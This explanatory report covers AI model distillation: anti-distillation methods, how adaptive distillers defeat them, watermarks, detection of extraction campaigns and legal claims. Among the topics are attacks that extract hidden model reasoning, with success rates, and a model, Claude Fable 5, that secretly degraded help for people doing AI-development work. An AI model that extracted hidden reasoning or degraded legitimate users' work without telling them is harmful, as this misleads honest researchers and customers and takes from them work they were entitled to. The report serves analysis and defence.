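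Nvidia is one of the few developers to publish post-training data, so outsiders can see that its Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, as Lambert noted in Interconnects in May. If Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3, outsiders could settle whether it trained on Claude's answers. They would still need a version of K3 trained without those answers to measure how much the answers helped.

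## Can a model's outputs be made useless for training?

A provider that can't keep distillers out could try to give them answers that are bad to learn from, which researchers call anti-distillation. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, set two conditions. A student model trained on the outputs should be worse at a chosen task than one trained on normal outputs, and the outputs should still be ones that the unaltered teacher might plausibly have written. Several methods roughly meet both conditions on small open models if the distiller trains on the outputs as received. A distiller who makes some effort usually recovers much of the lost ability, and the methods tend to make the product worse for paying customers.

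Most of the experiments use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 as the teacher, Llama-3.2-3B as the student, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as the main test.

### Why the two aims conflict

A customer who asks a model to work through a problem wants each step to be clear, relevant and correct, and a student model learns best from the same kind of text. If the provider muddles the steps, the student model learns to reason badly, but the customer can no longer check the answer.

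A provider can make a response's reasoning less useful for training while trying to leave the final answer unchanged. Many customers look only at the answer, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every token the same weight. If the answer takes up 10 of a response's 1,000 tokens, the reasoning contributes the other 990 terms in the student model's loss.

A defence's side effects are usually measured by the teacher model's accuracy, which doesn't capture the harm to people who read its reasoning. In the extreme case, the teacher still gets the right answer but its reasoning is full of meaningless fragments. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this "anti-distillation hacking" in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*.

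### Antidistillation sampling

The provider doesn't know what model the distiller will train, so Savani and colleagues use a small stand-in model called the proxy student. At each step, their method makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that would harm the proxy if it trained on them.

Testing this by actually training on every possible token would be far too slow. Instead, the provider calculates once how the proxy's weights $\theta$ would have to change for its loss on a set of maths problems to rise fastest. This direction is the gradient $g$. The provider then saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which is slightly worse at maths. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both copies give each candidate $x$ a probability, and the method compares the two:

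$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid x_{<t};\,\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid x_{<t};\,\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

If $\hat\Delta(x)$ is positive, the worsened copy finds the token more likely than the original does. Training the proxy on that token would then make it worse at maths. This works because a small training step on $x$ changes the maths loss in proportion to

$$g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x\mid x_{<t};\,\theta)$$

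and the same product is the rate at which the log-probability of $x$ changes as the weights move along $g$. Two predictions from the proxy therefore replace a separate training experiment for every token in the vocabulary.

The teacher then picks its next token from an adjusted distribution:

$$p_{\text{defended}}(x\mid x_{<t})\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x\mid x_{<t})}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

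Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it raises the score of tokens that harm the student.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\hat\Delta$ is −1, +1 and 0 for them. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.12. B was already a possible choice, so a single step still looks normal, but a trace contains hundreds of these shifts.

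In the original tests, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while training on its traces left the student scoring lower than it did without distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's outputs more random, harmed the student this much only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The effect carried over between model families, since the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model. Savani and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

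At 70% accuracy on GSM8K, the defended teacher makes more than twice as many mistakes as it does without the defence, when it scores about 87%. The defence also makes the teacher's text worse. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of an average defended trace had no meaningful content, and Dao and colleagues saw the teacher switch to another language in the middle of an English problem.

### Cleaner ways to spoil a trace

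Later methods try to keep the text readable. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher answer normally, then have a second model rewrite its reasoning. They used an automated search to find the best instructions for the rewriter, scoring candidates on proxy students. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewriting reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with normal traces, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones.

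The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, which Ma and colleagues say happened because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, is much larger than the teacher. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be protecting its best model, so it would have no better one to make the corrections. It would also have to run a second model on every response. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examined the same method and found that it can significantly reduce the quality of the traces.

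Hartman and colleagues instead delete sentences from the reasoning trace. Earlier research found that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an unusually strong influence on what follows. Many of them plan the next steps or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The method identifies them by checking which sentences the model's attention keeps returning to, and removes up to a set number of them once the teacher has finished. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy can't fall.

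Students learned less from the shortened traces, and a comparison with random deletions indicated that it mattered which sentences were removed. This is some evidence that the doubts and checks in a trace help a student learn, which the experiments on reconstructed traces had left unclear.

The table shows how the deletions affected the text. Another model scored the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the table gives it relative to the original traces.

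| Sentences deleted (at most) | Judge's score, MATH | Judge's score, GSM8K | Perplexity, MATH | Perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

A few deletions do little damage, but the traces for GSM8K are so short that 20 deletions remove almost all of the reasoning, which amounts to hiding it.

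Hartman and colleagues wanted a defence that distillers wouldn't notice, and they only partly succeeded. When only a few sentences are deleted, the shortened traces stay closer in meaning to the originals than traces from antidistillation sampling do. But distillers can easily calculate perplexity, and on MATH the deletions raised it far more than antidistillation sampling, which raised it by at most 7%.

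In October 2026, Dao and colleagues moved the defence into the teacher by training a small add-on, called a logit adapter, that adjusts the teacher's scores for the next token. The teacher's own weights don't change, and the proxy student is needed only during this training. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about 79% to 80%, the student reached 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling.

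Three points is a small improvement, but the adapter adds much less overhead than antidistillation sampling. On one H100 chip, the adapter slowed the teacher from 828.5 to 708.3 tokens per second and hardly changed its peak memory use. Antidistillation sampling slowed it to 465.1 and almost doubled the memory, because the proxy has to run alongside the teacher.

Hartman and colleagues describe another proposal, lossless anti-distillation sampling, in which the provider links the random choices behind similar requests from different accounts. No single answer gets worse, but a distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts should get less variety. The method would presumably do little against someone who collects one answer to each of many different questions.

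### When the distiller adapts

Most of these tests assume a passive distiller who asks each question once and trains on every response equally. Allouah and colleagues instead treat distillation as a game between the two sides. Let $v(x,y)$ be how useful response $y$ to question $x$ is for training. They prove that the teacher's best defence, within a limit on how far it may depart from its normal behaviour, is to make useful responses rarer:

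$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The student's best reply is to give useful responses more weight in training:

$$\pi_{\text{effective}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

Substituting the teacher's formula into the student's gives

$$\pi_{\text{effective}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v(x,y)}$$

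If both sides measure usefulness in the same way and the distiller sets $\eta$ equal to $\lambda$, the defence cancels out completely. In practice, the distiller can only estimate $v$, and it can't give extra weight to a response it never received. If the defence makes good responses rare, the distiller has to collect more responses to get enough good ones, so this kind of defence mostly makes copying more expensive.

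Allouah and colleagues tested this with a student that gives more weight to the traces that help it most. They also tried a cheaper defence of their own, called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's next-token probabilities with those of a weaker proxy. The defended teacher then favours text that the weaker model also finds plausible, so it shows less of what a student doesn't already know. These are the GSM8K results:

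| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by about 5 points and the passive student's by 23, but it lowers the adaptive student's by only about 5. On MATH, with either defence, a passive student scored 9% and an adaptive one 13%, compared with about 15% without a defence. The adaptive student made no extra requests and didn't edit the traces, so a real distiller could probably recover more of the lost performance.

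Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, gave the distiller other advantages. Cleaning up the collected text, which needs no extra requests, recovered much of the accuracy lost to antidistillation sampling. When the distiller could make twice as many requests as there were questions, it could ask again after wrong answers, and at the weaker settings its student did almost as well as one trained on normal traces.

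A provider can't easily prevent this by limiting requests, because the defence causes more wrong answers and honest customers also have to ask again. Libon and colleagues estimated how many requests a customer would need to get correct answers and gave the distiller the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for an almost complete recovery.

API design also matters. Some APIs let customers choose how the model's reply begins. When the distiller could do this, the student gained about 5 more points. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it.

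Libon and colleagues argue that a provider who relies on a weak defence may be worse off than one with no defence, because it stops looking for a better one. This warning is fair for a company that publishes a single impressive score, but it seems too strong for a provider that also monitors accounts. Even a defence that only doubles the number of requests an attacker must make gives that provider more activity to notice.

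Logit adapters have a similar weakness. Dao and colleagues tested a distiller who discards the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. At about 79% teacher accuracy, this filtering raised the student's score from 47.3% to 51.8% with the adapter, while antidistillation sampling held the student to 50.0%. The adapter lost its advantage over antidistillation sampling at this setting but kept a lead of about 3 points at the two milder ones.

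Rewritten traces have held up better so far. Ma and colleagues' student models did even worse when the distiller first paraphrased the traces with a small tool called Parrot, or gave more weight to the more informative steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026), a paper on a defence that mixes writing styles, reports that a stronger paraphraser, DIPPER, also failed to restore the student's accuracy.

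These tests are weak because a paraphraser changes the wording and order of sentences without working out the maths. A company that trains its own language models could use one to repair the reasoning, or to replace it with working reconstructed from the answer. A defence that keeps the answers correct can't prevent that.

### When reinforcement learning follows

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a distiller who goes on to train the student with RL. The teacher was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the student had 0.5 billion. At low, mild and high strength, the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse after distillation, but after RL, those trained on low- and mild-strength traces scored almost the same as one trained on normal traces.

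Only the highest strength did lasting damage, but a teacher that has lost 86% of its accuracy is useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even the 10% loss.

The student was a poor choice for this test, though, because even normal traces had raised its score by only about a point over RL alone. A defence that destroyed all of the traces' value would therefore have been hard to detect. The small Llama model gained far more from distillation and would have made the test clearer.

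RL could plausibly repair the damage, because it rewards correct answers and so should train away some of the bad habits the student learned from the spoiled traces. But RL needs some correct answers to learn from, and a strong enough defence could leave the student with too few. Nobody has shown how strong a defence would have to be to do this to a large model.

Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier evaluations they know of, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, stop right after distillation. A company that judges its own measures this way may overestimate how well they work.

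### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Providers that show only summaries of a model's reasoning also try to stop people from extracting the rest. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code. According to that account, Anthropic's API secretly adds descriptions of tools that don't exist to some sessions, presumably so that anyone who trains on the recorded text learns something useless.

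OpenAI reports that, in its internal tests, the average success rate of automated attacks on its hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for earlier reasoning and from 22.9% to 0.9% for current reasoning.

Collecting 1,000 traces of current reasoning, about as many as s1 needed, would take an attacker about 4,400 requests at the old rate and 111,000 at the new one. For earlier reasoning, the number rises from about 1,900 to 500,000. OpenAI noticed the July campaign when it reached 16,000 requests in two days, so this increase makes an attacker much easier to catch.

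A test like this can show that the new protections stop the attacks OpenAI tried, but not how well those protections would work against methods the attackers didn't find. Because the attackers are automated, OpenAI can repeat the test after every change.

The average also doesn't show how success varies from one method to another. If 99 methods never work and one works 90% of the time, the average is 0.9%, and a distiller only needs to find the one that works. One of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report began with this kind of search. OpenAI's average would be more reassuring if OpenAI also reported the success rate of the best method.

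### Marks that prove copying

A provider can also try to prove copying by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern, into its outputs and later checking whether a suspect model has picked it up. Ma and colleagues use "fingerprint" for a way to identify a model itself, for example after someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model against its licence. Other researchers use the two words more loosely. In distillation, any mark has to reach the new model through the text it is trained on.

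Older watermarks slightly change how often the teacher uses certain words. Ma and colleagues instead have the rewriter insert an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target phrase into 10% of the traces. A student trained on these traces tends to produce the target when given the trigger, and the provider can test a suspect model for this with a few questions. The table gives their results for a Llama student with 8 billion parameters. A false alarm means the test flagged a model that had never trained on marked text.

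| Watermark | Detected, 5 questions | Detected, 20 questions | False alarms, 5 questions | False alarms, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 94% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Secret signal in word probabilities | 1% | 6% | 2% | 16% |
| Preference for a chosen set of words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Message inserted directly | 77% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Association inserted by rewriting | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

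The synonym method flags nearly every model, and the two methods based on word probabilities almost never detect this student. The rewriting method works much better. It was less reliable on a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, detecting the mark 55% of the time with 5 questions but 99% with 20.

At a false alarm rate of 2%, a provider that ran the 20-question test once on each of 50 innocent models would expect to accuse one of them. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so even a measured rate of zero could mean a true rate of up to about 3%. The provider could repeat the test before making an accusation.

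In general, a distiller can defeat a watermark by paraphrasing the text or by finding and removing the marked passages. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that subtle patterns in text can survive paraphrasing. Ma and colleagues found that their watermark survived paraphrasing, filtering and a training method designed to remove watermarks. All three also made the student worse at maths.

These views are compatible, because Javaheri and colleagues mean subtle patterns in the wording, which paraphrasing destroys, while an association can survive in different words. But the paraphraser was again Parrot, and a capable language model that rewrote every trace from scratch might leave out an irrelevant remark. Ma and colleagues also assume that the distiller copies only one teacher and doesn't know what the mark is, and they didn't test whether the mark survives RL.

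If a watermark survives, it shows that marked text was in the training data, but not how the text got there or how much it improved the model. A developer could have bought transcripts from vendors, as SenseTime allegedly did, or picked up marked text from public web pages without querying the teacher.

### What readers and researchers lose

Hartman and colleagues point out that summaries can introduce errors and leave out important logical steps. But a customer who reads a summary at least knows that it is one, while someone who reads a spoiled trace may believe it shows how the model reached its answer. If the trace contains a mistake, they can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or the defence added it.

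Dao and colleagues checked 100 reasoning traces from defended teachers, 50 from each method. The reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of the adapter traces and 31 of the antidistillation sampling traces, a difference that could be due to chance. About a third of the traces were unsound, which matters to customers who rely on the reasoning. The check didn't include an undefended teacher, so some of the faults may have been there without the defenses.

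Deleting thought anchors is a particular problem for oversight. The method first removes sentences that express doubt, set out a plan or check the work, and these are the sentences that someone supervising an automated process needs most.

Outside researchers would lose some of their material if providers hid or altered reasoning traces. The discovery of thought anchors depended on full traces from open models, and s1 depended on traces from a closed one. Researchers can tell when traces are missing, but if a provider alters them without saying so, they may publish findings about the defence while thinking they are studying the model. An academic group that trains a small model on the outputs would get the same spoiled data as a commercial rival.

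Providers could limit this harm by applying the defence selectively. Both antidistillation sampling and logit adapters have adjustable strength, so a provider could leave it at zero for most customers and raise it for accounts it suspects of distillation. Honest customers would then get degraded answers only if the provider wrongly suspected them.

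## How are extraction campaigns detected, and at what cost to ordinary users?

A provider that wants to ban distillers, or give spoiled answers only to them, must first identify their accounts. A few requests are easy to spot because they ask outright for the model's hidden reasoning. Most look like ordinary work, such as the data-analysis prompt that Anthropic published in February. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when variations of such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

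### What gives a campaign away

The three US agencies behind the September advisory published a list of warning signs, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises. The table combines their list with Anthropic's. Every sign also has an innocent explanation, and the last column gives an example.

| Sign | Why it suggests a campaign | Who else might show it |
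|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | Software is sending the requests | A company that runs an AI agent overnight |
| A new subscription that reaches its limit almost at once | The operator expects to lose the account | A developer who signs up for one big job |
| Company-sized traffic on a single subscription | Many people or machines share it | A start-up saving money |
| Thousands of similar requests about one skill | A training set needs many examples of one kind | A researcher running a benchmark |
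| Accounts that act in step or share payment details | One operator controls them | A university class doing the same exercise |
| Sudden changes in identifying details | The account has moved to a new operator or route | Someone travelling or using a VPN |

Checking the number of requests per account exposes some campaigns but misses others. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, each account averaged a request every 100 seconds, which no person could keep up all day. But the July requests to OpenAI averaged about four per user over two days, and any limit low enough to stop them would have blocked nearly every customer. OpenAI had to look at the wording of the prompts instead, and The Tribune reports that the company found thousands more users by searching for related prompt patterns.

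### Why most flags can be wrong

Distillers are a tiny minority of customers, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts and 10,000 of them belong to campaigns. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That gives 9,000 correct flags and

$$0.005\times 9{,}990{,}000=49{,}950$$

wrong ones. The share of flags that are right is

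$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+49{,}950}\approx 15\%$$

Suppose the provider also requires evidence of coordination with other accounts before it acts, and this requirement clears 49 of every 50 honest accounts the detector flagged. The false flag rate then falls from 0.5% to 0.01%, which leaves 999 wrong flags, and about 90% of the remaining flags are correct.

That result assumes that the extra requirement doesn't cause the detector to miss any distillers. If it halved the number caught to 4,500, about 82% of the flags would still be correct, but 5,500 campaign accounts would keep operating. Flags also become less reliable as the provider removes distillers. If only 1,000 campaign accounts remained, the same detector, still catching 90% of them, would flag 900 along with about 1,000 honest accounts, so fewer than half its flags would be correct.

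Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its new filters against reasoning extraction, as quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It matters a great deal what the 0.1% is a share of. If it applies to each request and errors strike at random, a business that sends 1,000 requests has a

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one wrongful block. Real errors probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a few whose work resembles extraction would see many.

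### What happens to a flagged account

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over distillation, according to OKdiario. If 90% of those decisions were right, as in the better version of the example, a week with 10,000 actions would wrongly affect 1,000 honest customers.

Providers most often respond to extraction campaigns by banning accounts. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Proxy services soon replace the accounts they lose, so providers have made it harder to open new ones. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after July, and Anthropic introduced stricter checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most often. These checks add paperwork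 for students, security researchers and small companies, who often depend on those programmes for access.

Identity checks don't stop an attacker who has stolen a real customer's password, and banning the account locks out that customer. A September report by Google, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, describes campaigns that rotate requests across thousands of compromised credentials as well as fraudulent accounts.

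Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent offenders and, since 24 September, has charged for some requests that its filters block. This makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers can also be charged for requests blocked by mistake. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million.

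Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence in October suggested the new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which nobody has independently audited. It measures reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform, so a distiller who switched to another provider, or to rebuilding the reasoning from answers and summaries, would count as a success for the defenses. The reduction also can't be credited to account bans alone, because Anthropic simultaneously restricted how customers can reuse reasoning traces.

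Wrong decisions do less damage when the customer can see them. OpenAI warned in September that the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which serve a different purpose, may flag legitimate work and slow or stop even tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may be asked to review the flagged action, while a task sent through the API stops. Either interruption could be disruptive, but the user would know about it.

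Users could also see the mistakes in 2024, when OpenAI emailed people who had asked its first reasoning model about its thinking and threatened to cut off their access. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that some users said they were warned just for using the word "reasoning". They could at least compare notes and complain in public.

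### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", a change customers couldn't see. According to Help Net Security's account of the advice, providers can vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by different routes or make the style inconsistent. They can also send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. If distillation is confirmed, they can alter the answers themselves, again without notice.

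The sources differ on how sure a provider should be before it degrades an account's answers. The summary of the advisory uses the word "suspected", while CyberInsider describes the advice as meant for high-confidence cases. This difference matters because, with the first detector in the example, about 85% of the accounts that received worse answers would belong to honest customers.

There is a reasonable argument for secretly giving worse answers instead of banning accounts. A banned operator knows immediately that the provider has noticed, and may have a replacement account running within hours. Worse answers could waste the operator's money and weaken the training set before the operator notices.

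A hospital might use a closed model overnight to check patients' notes for dangerous drug combinations, sending thousands of similar requests on one narrow subject. If the provider mistook it for a distiller and quietly switched it to a weaker model, the hospital would be relying on a model it had never tested, and a missed drug interaction would look like an ordinary mistake. A ban would be much safer, because the system would stop and someone would call the provider.

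A researcher who runs a benchmark from a flagged account would have a similar problem and might publish scores for the wrong model. The provider suffers too, because customers who don't know they have been flagged can't appeal, and appeals are one of the main ways it could learn that its detector is wrong.

When a provider secretly degrades its model to stop distillation, the distiller may be the first to notice. The agencies say that the campaigns use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A hospital or a small business has little reason to keep testing whether its provider is still giving it the model it paid for, so the degradation probably lasts longest for users who were never its target.

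Some of the recommended changes are fairly harmless, since the hospital loses little if an answer is correct and only its style or route varies. Shallower reasoning and weaker models can do more harm, and it's hard to justify imposing them secretly on mere suspicion. Secrecy is much easier to justify when there is strong evidence that an account belongs to a coordinated network.

The agencies recommend that a provider tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes a model. This helps evaluators the provider already knows, but not a doctoral student with an ordinary account, because the provider doesn't know that the account it suspects belongs to a researcher.

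### The reaction to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had tried hidden limits for a related purpose three months before the advisory. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it said the model would quietly become less effective for people developing leading language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, in which the possible methods include changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and lightly fine-tuning it. Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

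The limits drew strong criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research work without telling the user, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Will Brown of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The limits also affected people who were only trying to evaluate the model and couldn't know whether its performance had been degraded.

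Anthropic apologised within days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restrictions but made them visible. Flagged requests now go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user each time. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* reports the company's explanation that hidden safeguards were quicker to introduce and caused fewer false positives. Hidden limits may cause fewer false positives because they are harder to probe, so the provider can draw them more narrowly.

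According to the announcement that Willison quotes, Fable's measures against distillation were visible from the start, and only its limits on AI development were hidden. Punto Informatico, however, describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation. The objections were therefore not replies to the agencies' advice, which came later, but they still apply to it, because degraded answers harm an honest researcher in the same way whichever suspicion led to them.

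### Accuracy and privacy

A provider that looks for evidence of coordination between accounts wrongly flags fewer honest customers, but it can find that evidence only by comparing payment details, addresses, timing and wording across accounts. This requires keeping more information about every customer.

Fable 5's safety classifiers, which cover much more than distillation, require Anthropic to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this storage, since it uses the other Claude models under an agreement that nothing is stored. A hospital or law firm might well make the same choice.

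PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relays a related worry from an X user, who thought Anthropic's attributions showed how easily it can identify its customers. Anthropic did trace some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It presumably always knew who its business customers were, since it takes their payments, but many people may not expect the company to look them up by name.

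Companies could make fewer mistakes by sharing evidence, because a campaign that looks small to each provider may be obvious in their combined evidence. Built In reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI also passed its July findings to the Forum and to government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. The agencies want cloud platforms and API aggregators to join in, and suggest sharing addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, which reveal less than the conversations would.

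Sharing evidence can also spread mistakes. If a second company treats the first one's suspicion as proof, a wrongly flagged customer loses access to both, and if the customer successfully appeals to one, the other may not find out. Companies could limit this by treating a shared address as a reason to investigate, not to ban.

### What detection can't reach

These detection methods don't work against conversation logs bought from third parties, such as the ones SenseTime allegedly used. As Tom's Hardware points out, the original users were legitimate. They asked varied questions for their own reasons, so their accounts show none of the warning signs. The provider's best option is probably to find the app or routing service that sold the logs and cut it off, but this doesn't recover the logs already sold.

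Distillers who need live access can switch providers, as Zhipu allegedly did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Suppose a thousand usable answers cost a distiller $500 from the best-defended provider, including the cost of banned accounts, and $40 from the worst-defended one. If the best-defended provider doubles its protection and the cost there rises to $1,000, the distiller can still get a thousand answers from the other provider for $40.

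Cloud companies host many closed models for their own customers, so a distiller blocked on the developer's API may get identical answers from them. OpenAI has said its next step is to give partner-hosted versions the same protections as its own products. A partner may not be in a hurry to add these protections, since it earns money from the traffic and most of the damage falls on others.

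## What can intellectual-property law and government policy do?

Banning an account does little harm to a distiller, which can open another or move to a provider with weaker protection. A court judgment or a sanction could do far more harm. But American law is poorly suited to distillation, mainly because it isn't clear that anyone owns the text a model writes. The US government has threatened penalties since April 2026 but had apparently imposed none for distillation by early December.

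### What a developer would have to prove

A developer that wanted to sue a distiller in the United States could try five main claims.

| Claim | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A valid agreement with the defendant, a breach of it, and resulting harm |
| Copyright infringement | Ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of original expression |
| Trade secret misappropriation | Information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and acquisition by "improper means" |
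| Unauthorised computer access | Intentional access without permission, information obtained, and usually at least $5,000 in losses |
| Fraud | A knowingly false statement about something important, reliance on it, and resulting harm |

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines how well AI companies could enforce their terms through claims like these. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, urge developers not to rely heavily on the terms.

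### Breach of the terms of use

A customer who agrees not to build a competing model from Claude's answers, and then does so, has broken a promise. But the promise may be hard to enforce because it restricts the copying of text that copyright probably doesn't protect. Federal copyright law determines what people may freely copy, and under a doctrine called preemption, some courts won't let a company use a contract to take that freedom away.

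In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X, which X's terms forbade. X didn't own the copyright in its users' posts, and a federal judge in California held that copyright law barred X from using state-law claims to control who copied them. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence against a man who resold telephone listings, although phone numbers can't be copyrighted.

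The Bright Data ruling weakens a developer's claims about how a rival used its text more than its claims about how the rival gained access. The judge considered X's claims about access to its computers separately and dismissed them because X hadn't properly alleged any harm. A closed model's answers aren't on a public page, so a distiller needs an account, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers restricts access regardless of what those customers do with the text.

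A contract also binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a customer can post a model's answers online, where a competitor who never accepted the terms can copy them. SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, could also argue that it never accepted the terms. A company that used a proxy service could say that only the proxy accepted them, although this defence would fail if the developer showed that the proxy was acting on the company's behalf.

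A developer that proved a breach would still have to show how much money it lost. The distiller usually paid for the answers, directly or through a proxy, so the real loss is the business that went to the copy. That loss is hard to calculate because nobody knows how much of a rival model's quality comes from distillation.

### Copyright in machine-written text

A computer scientist applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his machine as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Claude's answer to a maths problem has no human author either, unless the person who wrote the prompt contributed enough to count as one. In a distillation campaign, that person would be the distiller.

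Copyright in a model's weights doesn't help against distillation, because a distiller doesn't copy the weights. Henderson and Lemley also think courts may treat weights as purely functional, and so outside copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks, but only those that protect copyrighted works.

### Trade secrets

The weights are clearly a trade secret, but the distiller never gets them. The developer would have to argue that something in the outputs is secret, even though it sends them to customers. It would also have to show that the distiller used improper means. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as improper but expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A distiller would say it reverse engineered the model.

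The developer's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a private database of life-insurance prices and let the public request individual quotes on a website. A hacker hired by a competitor used software to collect about 43 million quotes. In 2020 an appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so much of the database by machine could be improper even though anyone could ask for a quote. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

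A distillation campaign looks similar, since any customer can get any one answer but no person could collect millions by hand. However, Compulife's database existed before the hacker copied from it, while Anthropic has no stored collection of Claude's answers to every possible question. This makes it harder to say which secret the distiller took.

Hidden reasoning fits trade-secret law much better. The provider withholds it from everyone, spends money to protect it and would lose an advantage if rivals had it. A company that used deceptive prompts to extract it would have trouble defending that as ordinary product testing, especially if the company had used a false identity. But no court has settled the matter, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

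### Computer access and fraud

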